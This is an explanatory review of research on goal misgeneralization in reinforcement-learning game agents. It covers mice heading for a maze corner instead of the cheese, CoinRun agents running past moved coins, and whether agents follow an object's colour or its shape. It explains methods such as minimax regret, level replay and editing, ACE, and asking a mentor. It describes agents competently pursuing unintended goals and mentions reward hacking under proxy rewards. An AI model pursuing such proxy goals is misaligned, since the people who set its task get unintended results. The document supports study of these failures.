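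A mouse that waits in an empty corner loses the whole reward, but one that collects unnecessary keys may only reach the chests a little late. If it takes 30 extra steps before opening three chests, the reward for each chest is multiplied by 0.999³⁰, or about 0.97, so the mouse loses only about 3 per cent of its return. With such a small L, training puts little pressure on the mouse to lose the habit, even if unusual levels are common. The mouse loses more if the detour makes it run out of time.

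Once a mouse reliably goes to the corner, it rarely finds cheese placed elsewhere. When it misses the cheese, it gets no reward. The update can then make going to the corner less likely, but without an episode that ends at the cheese, it has little to reinforce instead. Levels with cheese outside the corner may therefore be most useful early in training, while the mouse still moves about at random.

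### Is there a safe percentage?

The thresholds of 1, 2 and 10 per cent come from different games, with different pictures, training lengths and supplies of levels, so they do not establish a general rule. The measures also differ. Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured average return. How much variation is enough also depends on the agent's purpose. A developer might accept one failure in twenty from an agent collecting coins in a video game, but not from a robot that has to go to the right place.

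If a level generator produces some levels that can't be solved, the percentage of unusual levels overall can differ from the percentage among solvable levels. In *Cheese in the Corner*, walls cut off the cheese in about 18 per cent of usual levels but only about 7 per cent of unusual ones. A mixture with 10 per cent unusual levels therefore has about 11 per cent among the levels the mouse can solve. The difference is small here, but it would matter in a game where one kind of level was much harder to finish.

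Researchers can measure the threshold for their own agent by training several agents at each of several shares and testing them with the object at every position. They would need to measure it again if they changed the game, network or training budget.

Developers also need to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues regard this as a core difficulty with diverse training data, because developers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before they use the system. Moving the coin worked in CoinRun because the researchers already suspected that its fixed position was the problem. The agent still started on the left in every level, so it could rely on that without losing reward, however often the coin moved.

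## Can training find the rare levels that expose a positional habit?

Training can find these levels if they turn up at least occasionally among the levels that the algorithm samples, or if the algorithm can create them by editing other levels. Adaptive methods look for levels where the agent earns much less than it could, and train on those more often than ordinary training does. In *Cheese in the Corner*, when 1 per cent of sampled levels had the cheese outside the corner, ordinary training failed to teach the mouse to follow it, but all the adaptive methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried succeeded. The developer doesn't have to know beforehand that the corner is the problem.

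Other methods use information the training reward does not provide, such as pictures from the test levels, an expert's help or a description of the goal in words. Their results have been more mixed.

### Regret

A policy's regret in a level is the best return that any policy could earn there minus the return that this policy earns:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, V is the average return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. The table gives the regret, at γ = 0.999, of a mouse that walks to the corner and stays there.

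| Level | Best possible return | Return of the corner policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 20 steps away | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese away from the corner and the route to it, 12 steps away | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The corner policy has high regret only in levels where its habit lowers its return. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes regret as low in easy levels and highest in levels that are difficult but solvable. But a level with moved cheese can have high regret without being difficult, because a mouse that can get through the maze may go to the wrong place.

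The last row shows why searching for low returns would not work as well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with an algorithm that searched for the levels with the lowest return. In *Cheese in the Corner*, about 80 per cent of the levels it stored had the cheese walled off, at most of the shares tested, so the agents had little reward to learn from and did badly even when the cheese was in the corner. An algorithm that searches for high regret soon drops these levels.

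### Minimax regret

Ordinary training tries to maximise the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. The minimax-regret objective instead looks for the policy whose regret is lowest in the worst case:

minimise over π: max over Λ of G(π, Λ)

Λ is a mixture of levels, and G(π, Λ) is the average regret of policy π over that mixture. An algorithm called the adversary chooses the mixture that gives the current policy the highest regret, while training changes the policy to reduce that regret.

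When the cheese is moved in 1 per cent of levels, the corner policy loses only about 0.01 on average in ordinary training. An adversary that can choose any mixture of levels will use only the ones with moved cheese, where the policy loses 0.99. As the mouse learns to get the cheese in those levels, regret there falls and the adversary has to switch to other levels where the policy does badly.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve, its average return at test time is within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of levels the test uses. This bound does not depend on the share of moved levels in the original training mixture.

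A policy that takes the best route in every level has no regret, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in the worst mixture of levels, and therefore at most ε in the test mixture.

Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best return on every possible mixture must be within ε of the minimax-regret optimum. A developer who wants that guarantee therefore needs a policy this close to the optimum, though another training method could produce one.

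### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 2 depends on several conditions:

- **The agent can train in the levels that expose the habit.** The developer need not identify them, but they must be among the levels the adversary can choose.
- **The reward is correct in those levels.** If the reward function paid for reaching an empty corner, the corner policy would have no regret there.
- **The policy can see the whole level.** This is true of the three grid games but not of CoinRun.
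- **The adversary finds the worst mixture.** If its choice falls short of the highest possible regret by δ, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ.

If the adversary has only seen levels with the cheese in the corner, the corner policy has no regret in any level the adversary can choose. The true maximum regret is 0.99, so the adversary's shortfall δ is also 0.99, and the guarantee allows almost any behaviour.

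When an agent has a limited view, some regret may be unavoidable. Suppose a corridor forks and the coin is out of view, equally likely to be on either branch. If a wrong turn forfeits the whole reward, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the reward. A habit that causes less regret than that in other levels does not raise the worst case, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing levels that expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refined objective that continues to reduce regret in the remaining levels once it can't improve the worst ones.

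Getting the reward right in unusual levels may be the hardest condition to meet outside games. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests, as future work, using minimax regret when the designer has only a proxy for the true reward. The adversary would vary how closely the proxy correlates with the true reward instead of varying the level. The method would still need a range of possible correlations to search.

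### Replaying and editing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two algorithms that approximate the adversary. Both keep a buffer of 4,096 levels and train the agent only on levels from it.

Robust prioritized level replay, which Jiang and colleagues developed in 2021, alternates between searching and replaying:

1. **Search.** The algorithm samples 256 new levels from the original mixture and runs the agent in them without training it. It estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest regret in the buffer.
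2. **Replay.** The algorithm draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with high regret. It trains the agent on them and updates the regret estimates.

Training averages two search rounds for every replay round. A rare level with moved cheese can therefore affect many training updates instead of one, while its regret stays high.

ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues developed in 2022, adds a third step. After each replay round, it copies the levels just used and makes twelve random changes to each copy, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the mouse's starting square. It then estimates the agent's regret in the copies and keeps the best ones. In the main experiments these edits never moved the cheese, but they could turn one level with moved cheese into many similar ones.

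Searching for rare levels takes extra compute. In the two cheese games, a training run took about 80 minutes with either adaptive algorithm and about 40 minutes with ordinary training, for the same number of agent training steps.

### Estimated and exact regret

Both algorithms require the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. The researchers compared an *estimated* version, which uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level, with an *exact* version, which computes the best return with a program that solves the level.

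In a level with the cheese 12 steps from the start, the best possible return is 0.99. If a mouse with the corner habit once reached the cheese by chance after 60 steps, its highest return there is 0.999⁵⁹, or about 0.94. The estimated regret is then 0.94, close enough to the true value for the level to stay in the buffer. If the mouse has never found the cheese, its highest return and estimated regret are both 0, so the algorithm can't distinguish this level from one where the cheese is walled off.

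The estimate is therefore least reliable when the habit is strongest, unless the mouse came across the cheese in that level early in training, while it was still exploring.

### How rare can the moved levels be?

In all three games, the adaptive methods followed the intended goal at some proportions of unusual levels in the training mixture where ordinary training failed. In *Cheese in the Corner*, some of them succeeded even when unusual levels made up less than 1 per cent of the mixture. Except in one case in *Keys and Chests*, the adversary chose unusual levels more often than they occurred in the original mixture, as the theory predicts.

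Every method failed below some share of unusual levels, except ACCEL with exact regret, which performed well in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 per cent. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust adaptive method overall. As unusual levels became rarer, the adversary found fewer to put in the buffer.

When 0.001 per cent of levels have the cheese moved out of the corner, ACCEL should sample only about 16 of them during training. ACCEL's edits didn't move the cheese, so the mouse would have trained with cheese in the corner and at most about 16 other squares, on a grid of 169 squares. The mouse's high average score on randomly placed cheese suggests that it learned a rule that also applied to squares where it hadn't trained with cheese.

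The adaptive methods were also less sensitive to a misleading clue that was easy to read. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the extra grids marking the dish had misled agents in ordinary training but made little difference to the adaptive methods. The adversary chose about the same share of unusual levels regardless of how many grids marked the dish.

Even when the unusual levels in *Cheese in the Corner* placed the cheese only within a block around the corner, the adaptive methods found and replayed them. In some cases this was enough for the mouse to follow cheese across the whole maze.

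### When the estimate is wrong

In *Keys and Chests*, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The levels that expose the habit have only three chests, and a mouse that is still learning is unlikely to reach many of them by chance. Its highest return in those levels stays low, and so does the estimated regret. The usual levels have ten chests, so a high return by chance is more likely.

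The adversary therefore favoured the wrong levels. ACCEL's ability to multiply levels seems to have made this worse, since ACCEL underperformed simple replay with the same regret estimate. The extra search helps only if that estimate is good enough to guide it.

Exact regret solved this problem, but it required a program written for the game. For each level, the program compared 21,600 possible orders for collecting three keys and opening three chests. Developers could not compute exact regret this way for most real tasks.

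*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares other ways to approximate regret. PAIRED trains a second agent and uses its return as an estimate of the best possible return, but this agent may get no useful learning signal, which makes the estimate poor. FARR trains an agent to solve each level whose regret it needs, which would take a lot of compute with millions of levels.

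The same work studies an easier case, a deterministic task where the agent only has to stay safe. One safe run shows that the level can be solved and reveals the best possible result. *Cheese in the Corner* is almost as convenient, because weak discounting makes one slow success worth nearly as much as the fastest. In *Keys and Chests*, by contrast, opening one chest gives little information about whether the mouse could have opened three.

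### What if no moved levels turn up?

Replay cannot help if the cheese is in the corner in every sampled level, because there is nothing unusual to keep. ACCEL's main version also fails, since its edits leave the cheese where it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested other kinds of edits:

| What the edits do to the cheese | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave it in place | Better than the next two versions when moved levels are rare, but no help when there are none |
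| Place it again in every copy, usually in the corner, with the same share of random positions as the original mixture | Worse, because most copies of a moved level return to the corner |
| Leave it in place in about 35 per cent of copies and place it again in the rest as above | Between the previous two |
| Put it in a random square in every copy | Works even when the original mixture has no moved levels |

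The last version worked with both estimated and exact regret. The developer had effectively added the missing variety through the editing tool instead of the level generator. A tool that could change only walls would not have exposed the corner habit.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that minimax regret should become more useful as AI systems improve, because more capable systems would be better at finding or building levels with high regret. But a better adversary would not correct a reward function that gives the wrong reward in those levels.

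### Unlabelled levels and one bit of feedback

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun habit without using any reward from levels where the coin had been moved. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), looks for different reward functions that fit the training data and uses new, unlabelled data to tell them apart.

After training on ordinary levels, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. It mostly moved right, and it saved the images from the first 50 steps. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

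A person could then look at a high-scoring picture for each candidate and choose the correct candidate, which provides one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent, without any human choice, to maximise the average of the two candidates.

The researchers tested both on 50,000 different levels with moved coins. The last two columns of the table show the results after the earlier correction for accidental pickups. The first of these uses the crude policy's 55.50 per cent as the accident rate, and the second uses the standard agent's 59.13 per cent.

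| Agent | Coins collected | Estimated pursuit, lower accident rate | Estimated pursuit, higher accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.13% | 8% | 0% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 22% | 15% |
| ACE with one bit | 71.70% | 36% | 31% |

These estimates rest on the same rough assumptions as before, but the improvement is much too large to be sampling error across 50,000 levels. The ACE agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

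The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not report the score of an agent trained with rewards for moved coins, so it is hard to say how many of those misses were avoidable. Their title, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, overstates this result.

ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it generates its candidates, so the result is difficult to reproduce. Two of the paper's researchers, including Armstrong, worked at Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE. The method also needs pictures from the new kind of level, and a human choice can help only if one of the candidates is the intended goal.

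### Asking a mentor

An agent could instead ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of each level and an expert agent with the coin moved. At any step in the test, the first agent could ask for help and take the expert's action instead of its own.

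The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty based on the agent's action probabilities. With one measure, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had an unusually low probability compared with training. They set a range of thresholds and compared the methods by how often the agent got the coin for a given amount of help, using 1,000 levels.

All five methods did better than no help, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. An agent with a strong habit of moving right can be confident in its action when it makes the mistake.

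Trinh and colleagues then used a separate network to measure how much each observation differed from those in training. One version took the game picture as input and the other took the agent's internal activity. The internal version did better than the action-based methods, but the picture version was only slightly better than them. An agent that asked for help at random moments also beat the action-based methods, and it did about as well as the internal version. Random requests probably worked because they were spread across the level, so the expert could often guide the agent before it passed the coin.

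To see how much better a request rule could be, the researchers trained two rules on levels with moved coins. Both far outperformed the other methods, and even the expert acting alone. The rule based on the game picture triggered requests for help in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule based on the agent's internal activity triggered them in 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, and tended to do so near ledges, which often had coins on them.

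Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent's internal activity did not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because a rule might fail to use information available to it. If they are right, a method that relies only on the agent's internal activity can't reliably detect a misplaced coin at any threshold.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 19 environments, including Procgen games, and let the agent take back control after receiving help. It compared 23 methods for deciding who should act. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best rule the researchers could train with access to the test conditions.

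Choosing a rule before deployment is difficult because the agent has no expert to practise with. Danesh and colleagues simulate this practice by letting the fully trained agent play the expert and a weaker copy, trained on fewer levels, play the agent that needs help. But the weaker copy mainly lacks skill, while a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is skilled but heads for the wrong place. A rule that works well in the simulation may therefore be worse at detecting a positional habit.

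### Describing the goal in words

In training, an agent earns the same reward whether it goes to the cheese or to the corner, but "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" are different instructions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2023 master's thesis by Giulio Starace that explores whether describing the task to an agent in natural language can make it more likely to learn the intended goal.

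Instructions can help only if the agent has learned to use them. If a mouse is always told "go to the cheese" in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, it can ignore the instruction and still earn full reward. It would need practice with other instructions, such as going to differently coloured objects in different places, so that ignoring the words reduced its reward.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, use language at a different stage. A large language model examines the agent's policy during training and suggests situations where it might fail. The researchers run the agent in those situations and train a reward model on the language model's preferences between its behaviours. Because the language model helps choose the situations and also judges the agent's behaviour in them, an error about the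 goal could affect both steps.

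## When an agent does follow the object, which of its features does it follow?

The feature varies by experiment. In a maze test by Langosco and colleagues, the agent followed the object's colour, while Brown and Young's agents tended to follow its shape. Moving the object around during training removes its usual place as a misleading clue, but the object still has a colour and a shape. Another object may also usually appear with it, as a dish did under the cheese in one of the grid games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. An agent that follows any of these will reach the object wherever it is, and so will pass a moved-object test.

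### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in Procgen mazes where the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. Heading for anything yellow would have earned the same reward as heading for diagonal lines of any colour. For the test, they put a yellow gem and a red diagonal line at random places in each maze. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 runs, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner.

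With 102 runs the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the preference is not due to chance. Langosco and colleagues left out mazes where the mouse had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. They do not mention leaving out mazes where the gem lay on the way to the line, so that a mouse seeking the line would have touched the gem first. If they kept those mazes, 89 per cent slightly overstates the preference for yellow.

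Training never rewarded one feature over the other, so the result counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the mouse to collect lines.

### Was it really colour?

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that shrinking the game's pictures can erase the objects in them. The game reduces each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network receives it, which leaves each square in the largest mazes only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line had vanished from the shrunken picture about half the time, and the gem about 20 per cent of the time.

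This gives the gem an advantage. Suppose a mouse has no preference, goes to whichever object is visible, and picks at random when both or neither are. It would choose the gem in 65 per cent of mazes (0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5)). That is well below 89 per cent, so poor visibility probably explains only part of the result.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that stayed visible. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each on 1,000 new levels. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20 per cent of the time, so the researchers treated a rate of 80 per cent as a full preference. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference.

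When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. A network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. The table shows what would be visible in each grid against a black background.

| Grid the agent relies on | Yellow gem and red line | Yellow gem and green line |
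|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible | Only the gem visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible |

When only the gem is visible, the agent goes to it. When both objects are visible, they look equally bright, and the agent can choose by shape. On this account, an agent that seems to follow colour may simply be unable to detect the other object in the grid it uses.

The choice of grid is arbitrary and can change with the random seed. Of 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, roughly half preferred a red line to a green one, and the rest preferred the green. Agents that favoured green over red also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second.

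Some other factor must also be involved. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the object. They expected these agents to agree with each other, but the agents split about evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not explain the split.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated the maze competently. Testing only a few seeds would probably not have revealed this agent.

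### A ranking of 24 objects

Brown and Young tested many more combinations of colour and shape. Each episode uses a new 8-by-8 maze in which each square has a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. The agent and the goal start in random open squares, so the agent cannot use position to work out which object earns the reward. Each square is 16 pixels wide, which gives the network a coarse but recognisable picture of the object.

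The goals were 12 objects, combining three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. That gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents. They trained another 190 agents with an extra, unrewarded object in the maze, for a total of 298.

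The test added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, circle and hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which give the 276 pairs mentioned earlier.

The fixed score per object described earlier is an Elo score, as used to rate chess players, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In some episodes the agent reached neither object, so Brown and Young treated "neither" as a competitor and set its score to zero. A negative score means the agent is more likely to ignore the object than to reach it. Most objects had negative scores for most agents, so learning to pursue one object did not make agents pursue objects in general.

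These scores predicted the favoured object in 89.73 per cent of the pairs held out from the fitting, so 24 numbers summarise an agent's 276 separate choice rates fairly well. That percentage covers only the clearer choices, where the two rates differed by at least 10 percentage points. A consistent ranking also doesn't show which features it is based on, since a network that responded only to the number of red pixels could have a perfectly consistent ranking too.

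### What the ranking depended on

Brown and Young scored each feature, such as "red" or "cross", by averaging the scores of all the objects that have it. They found three patterns in the agents trained without an extra object.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds.

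**Preferences from early training persist.** An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage.

An agent that has already learned to pursue one feature of a goal learns less about the goal's new features. An agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red grew stronger instead. The order of the two stages could make a large difference when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they did not.

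The training curves suggest why blocking happens. Performance often drops when the goal changes and then recovers, but for some pairs of goals it does not drop, because the agent already pursues a feature of the new goal. An agent that heads for anything red will reach the red cross from the start, so training does little to teach it about crosses.

### Predicting preferences from the training sequence

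Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, describes each agent by ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object's value is a weighted sum of these numbers. For each stage of training, the method raises the goal object's value towards a fixed target, and the next stage starts from the resulting numbers.

In a simplified example, the target is 1, every feature's value starts at 0, and colour and shape share each increase equally.

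| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Red and cross split the remaining 0.5 equally, so red rises to 0.75 and cross reaches 0.25, half of what it would have had without the earlier stage. The diamond keeps its value.

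The real method shares the increases unequally. Its 57 settings are the same for all 298 agents and mostly control how fast each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others. In the fitted version, the cross has a strength of 8.9, the ring and plus about 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Three of the four training shapes are stronger than any colour, but the diamond is weaker than red and blue, which fits the agent's preference for red objects over diamonds.

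With near-ties again excluded, the method correctly predicted for 87.71 per cent of pairs which object an agent would reach more often. Accuracy fell to 79.03 per cent when Brown and Young left out the runs that reached neither object. These figures come from the agents used to fit the settings, but the method's error was hardly larger on training sequences it had not been fitted to. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

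### Why did colour win in one study and shape in the other?

Langosco and colleagues offered one choice between two particular objects, while Brown and Young averaged over many objects and training sequences. Agents can tend to follow shape on average even if some follow colour, as one did in the red diamond case.

Several differences in the design could also matter, but nobody has changed them one at a time, so the following explanations are conjecture.

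- **Image size.** An object that is two pixels wide has a colour but hardly any shape. In Brown and Young's pictures, each object has a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so the network has much more to learn a shape from.
- **The objects.** Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained an image classifier on pictures with a circle and a square, whose colours both helped to predict the right answer. The classifier relied more on whichever was larger, even when it was the less reliable clue. The gem survives shrinking more often than the thin line, so it may have attracted the mouse partly through its size.
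- **Colours and backgrounds.** The Procgen mazes have varied textures that are brighter in some colour grids than in others, which can hide an object in one grid and not in another. Brown and Young's red, blue and green objects each use a single grid, while yellow uses two.
- **The network.** Both studies used convolutional networks trained with PPO, but with different designs.

Research on image classifiers does not settle which features an agent follows. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation predicted the answer equally well. All three relied on colour far more than on the other features. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favour features with short descriptions because many more settings of the weights produce simple rules than complicated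 ones. The objects were large enough to have a clear shape, so image size alone probably doesn't determine whether a network follows colour or shape.

By contrast, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues found in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, grouped objects by shape rather than colour. The strength of that preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed. Brown and Young cite both this work and *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) in support of their own result. The second paper supports it less well, because its network needed fewer examples to learn to sort objects by colour than by shape.

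Brown and Young's finding about shape depends on the pattern across many agents, because any one agent's preference might change with another seed.

### What a passed test means

If an agent reaches a moved object much more often than it would by chance, its movements depend on something that moves with the object. This could be the object's colour in one of the three image channels, its outline, its size, or another object that moves with it. The test rules out a purely positional habit, but an agent that appears to pursue the cheese may only be heading for a small yellow patch.

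An agent could find a moved object by searching efficiently, without responding to any of the object's features, so the comparison with accidental pickups matters here too. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents had apparently learned to search a small maze this way. They reached invisible objects in 38 steps on average, while an agent moving at random took 96.

To find out which feature an agent follows, researchers have to vary the object's features separately, just as the original test separated the object from its location. They can change its colour or shape, remove an object that appeared alongside it, or offer two objects that each share a different feature with the original. Any feature they leave unchanged could still explain the agent's behaviour.

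How much it matters which feature an agent follows depends on where the agent will be used. If a mouse only meets yellow cheese in mazes with nothing else yellow, following the colour works as well as following the cheese. If the mouse was earlier trained to reach a different object, it may collect the cheese in every test level and still turn aside when that object appears next to the cheese, which a test with one object per maze can't reveal.

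## Does a failed test show a wrong goal or a missing skill?

A failed test points to a wrong goal only if the agent could see the object, had the skills to reach it and recognised it in its new place. The evidence that these conditions hold is better for Maze than for CoinRun, where all three are partly in doubt. In Maze, the mouse can see the whole maze, it practised every kind of turn in training, and researchers have found where the best-studied network represents the cheese's position.

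Some critics go further and object that talk of goals adds nothing to a description of what the agent does, or that too many goals fit the same behaviour.

### Could the agent see the coin?

CoinRun shows the agent only its surroundings, with the character always in the centre of the picture (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *Network Randomization*). The networks Langosco and colleagues used had no memory, so once the coin has left the picture, an agent that pursues coins will behave like one that ignores them.

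The lack of memory causes mistakes even in ordinary levels. *Understanding RL Vision*, by Jacob Hilton's team, reports that the team's CoinRun agent failed in about 1 of every 200 levels, often because it had to act on a single picture. In one level, a moving enemy briefly hid a saw and the agent jumped into it.

Researchers can rule out misses caused by unseen coins by counting only the coins that came into view. The picture extends as far behind the character as ahead of it, so a coin on the agent's path is visible before the agent reaches it and for a while afterwards. A coin high above the path may never appear. Langosco and colleagues reported one miss rate for all positions, so the share of unseen coins is unknown. In one level, the agent of Armstrong and colleagues kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was still in the picture. An unseen coin can't explain that miss,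 but it is only one case.

In Maze, the network receives a picture of the whole maze at every step, so the mouse never needs to remember where the cheese was.

### Could it make the necessary moves?

The CoinRun controls include "left" and "jump left", but the agent had little reason to go back for anything during training. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so it almost always appeared in the right half of the picture. Reaching a coin in the left half requires a response that training never rewarded.

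This may explain why agents don't return for a coin, but not why they pass it. The character starts at the left, so every moved coin is ahead of it at some point. Langosco and colleagues put coins only in places the agent could reach, and their agent still generally ignored them. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent collected moved coins only slightly more often than a crude policy that ignores the screen.

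Some coins require harder moves, such as climbing to a side platform. adamShimi noticed in jbkjr and Langosco's results that agents trained with more randomly placed coins died or got stuck more often. adamShimi wondered whether these agents had learned that running right was not enough but had not become competent at anything more complicated.

A cleaner CoinRun test would use only coins that are in view, ahead of the agent, and reachable with moves it makes in ordinary levels. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Armstrong and colleagues reported separate results for such coins.

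Shah and colleagues' definition of a capability suggests another test. They provisionally call a model capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with only a little tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. Armstrong and colleagues' ACE agent went back for a coin after further training only one two-thousandth as long as the original, so it probably already had most of the necessary skill. But the extra training could have changed what the agent pursued, improved its detection of coins or given it practice at turning left, and the result does not show which.

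In Maze, a missing skill is a less plausible explanation for failure. The routes to the corner led left and down as well as up and right, so the mouse practised every move it needs to turn towards the cheese at a decision square. The network that Mini and colleagues studied reached the cheese in 71 per cent of the informative mazes, so it can follow such routes.

Researchers sometimes use the term "goal misgeneralization" for failures that look more like missing skill. In the DistShift case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, the policy is a readable decision tree. The tree's rules solved the one training layout but did not encode "go to the goal", and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The study calls this goal misgeneralization, but under Langosco and colleagues' definition, getting stuck is a capability failure unless the agent is competently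 pursuing something else.

### Did it recognise the object?

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent might not recognise the coin in a new place. Their definition of goal misgeneralization concerns behaviour, so they would still apply the term if the agent competently went somewhere else. A developer would also want to know whether the agent recognised the coin, since an agent that can't recognise it needs different training from one that recognises it and runs past.

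The value estimates in CoinRun did not depend on whether a coin was visible, which suggests that the network hardly responded to moved coins. One reason may be that the coin was next to a wall in every training level, so the network learned to detect something like "yellow shape beside a wall". *Understanding RL Vision* provides weak evidence for this from one incident, in which the critic's estimated chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin.

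Failing to find a coin detector would not prove that the network can't detect coins. When Hilton's team edited its network to suppress a feature that responded to saws, the share of levels the agent failed because of saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent. When the team left the network unedited and made the saws invisible, the share was 32.20 per cent. The edited network must therefore have had other ways to detect saws, and the same could be true of coins.

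A general failure of vision is unlikely, because it would affect much more than the coin. When Lee and colleagues trained agents on one CoinRun level and then changed only the style of the background, success fell from 100 per cent to about 35 per cent. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the picture. Moving the coin leaves the rest of the scenery unchanged, and the agent still dodges enemies.

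There is direct evidence that the maze network registers the cheese. Mini and colleagues examined a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that forms a coarse map of the picture. When the researchers moved the cheese, the high values in eleven of the channels moved with it.

To check whether the mouse used this information, they replaced the values in these eleven channels with values from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11 per cent. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, although the 11 per cent suggests that they carry some other information too.

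Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, picked to correspond to a chosen place on the map. The mouse often went there, but it ignored some of these places, just as it ignored some real cheese. So the network can represent the cheese, use its position and still take the mouse elsewhere.

These experiments do not rule out every skill problem. Redirecting the mouse worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from its usual route to the top right. The attraction to those squares may be weaker, or the network may be worse at finding the way to them.

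The channels also come from a network trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block, so learning to locate the cheese was useful. A network trained with the cheese always in the corner square could succeed without locating it and may lack these channels.

### Does the word "goal" add anything?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the policy only maps pictures to actions, and that "it pursues the corner" loosely describes the result. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this dispute into a calculation that compares two ways of describing a system: as an agent, by what it is trying to achieve, or as a device, by how it reacts to its inputs.

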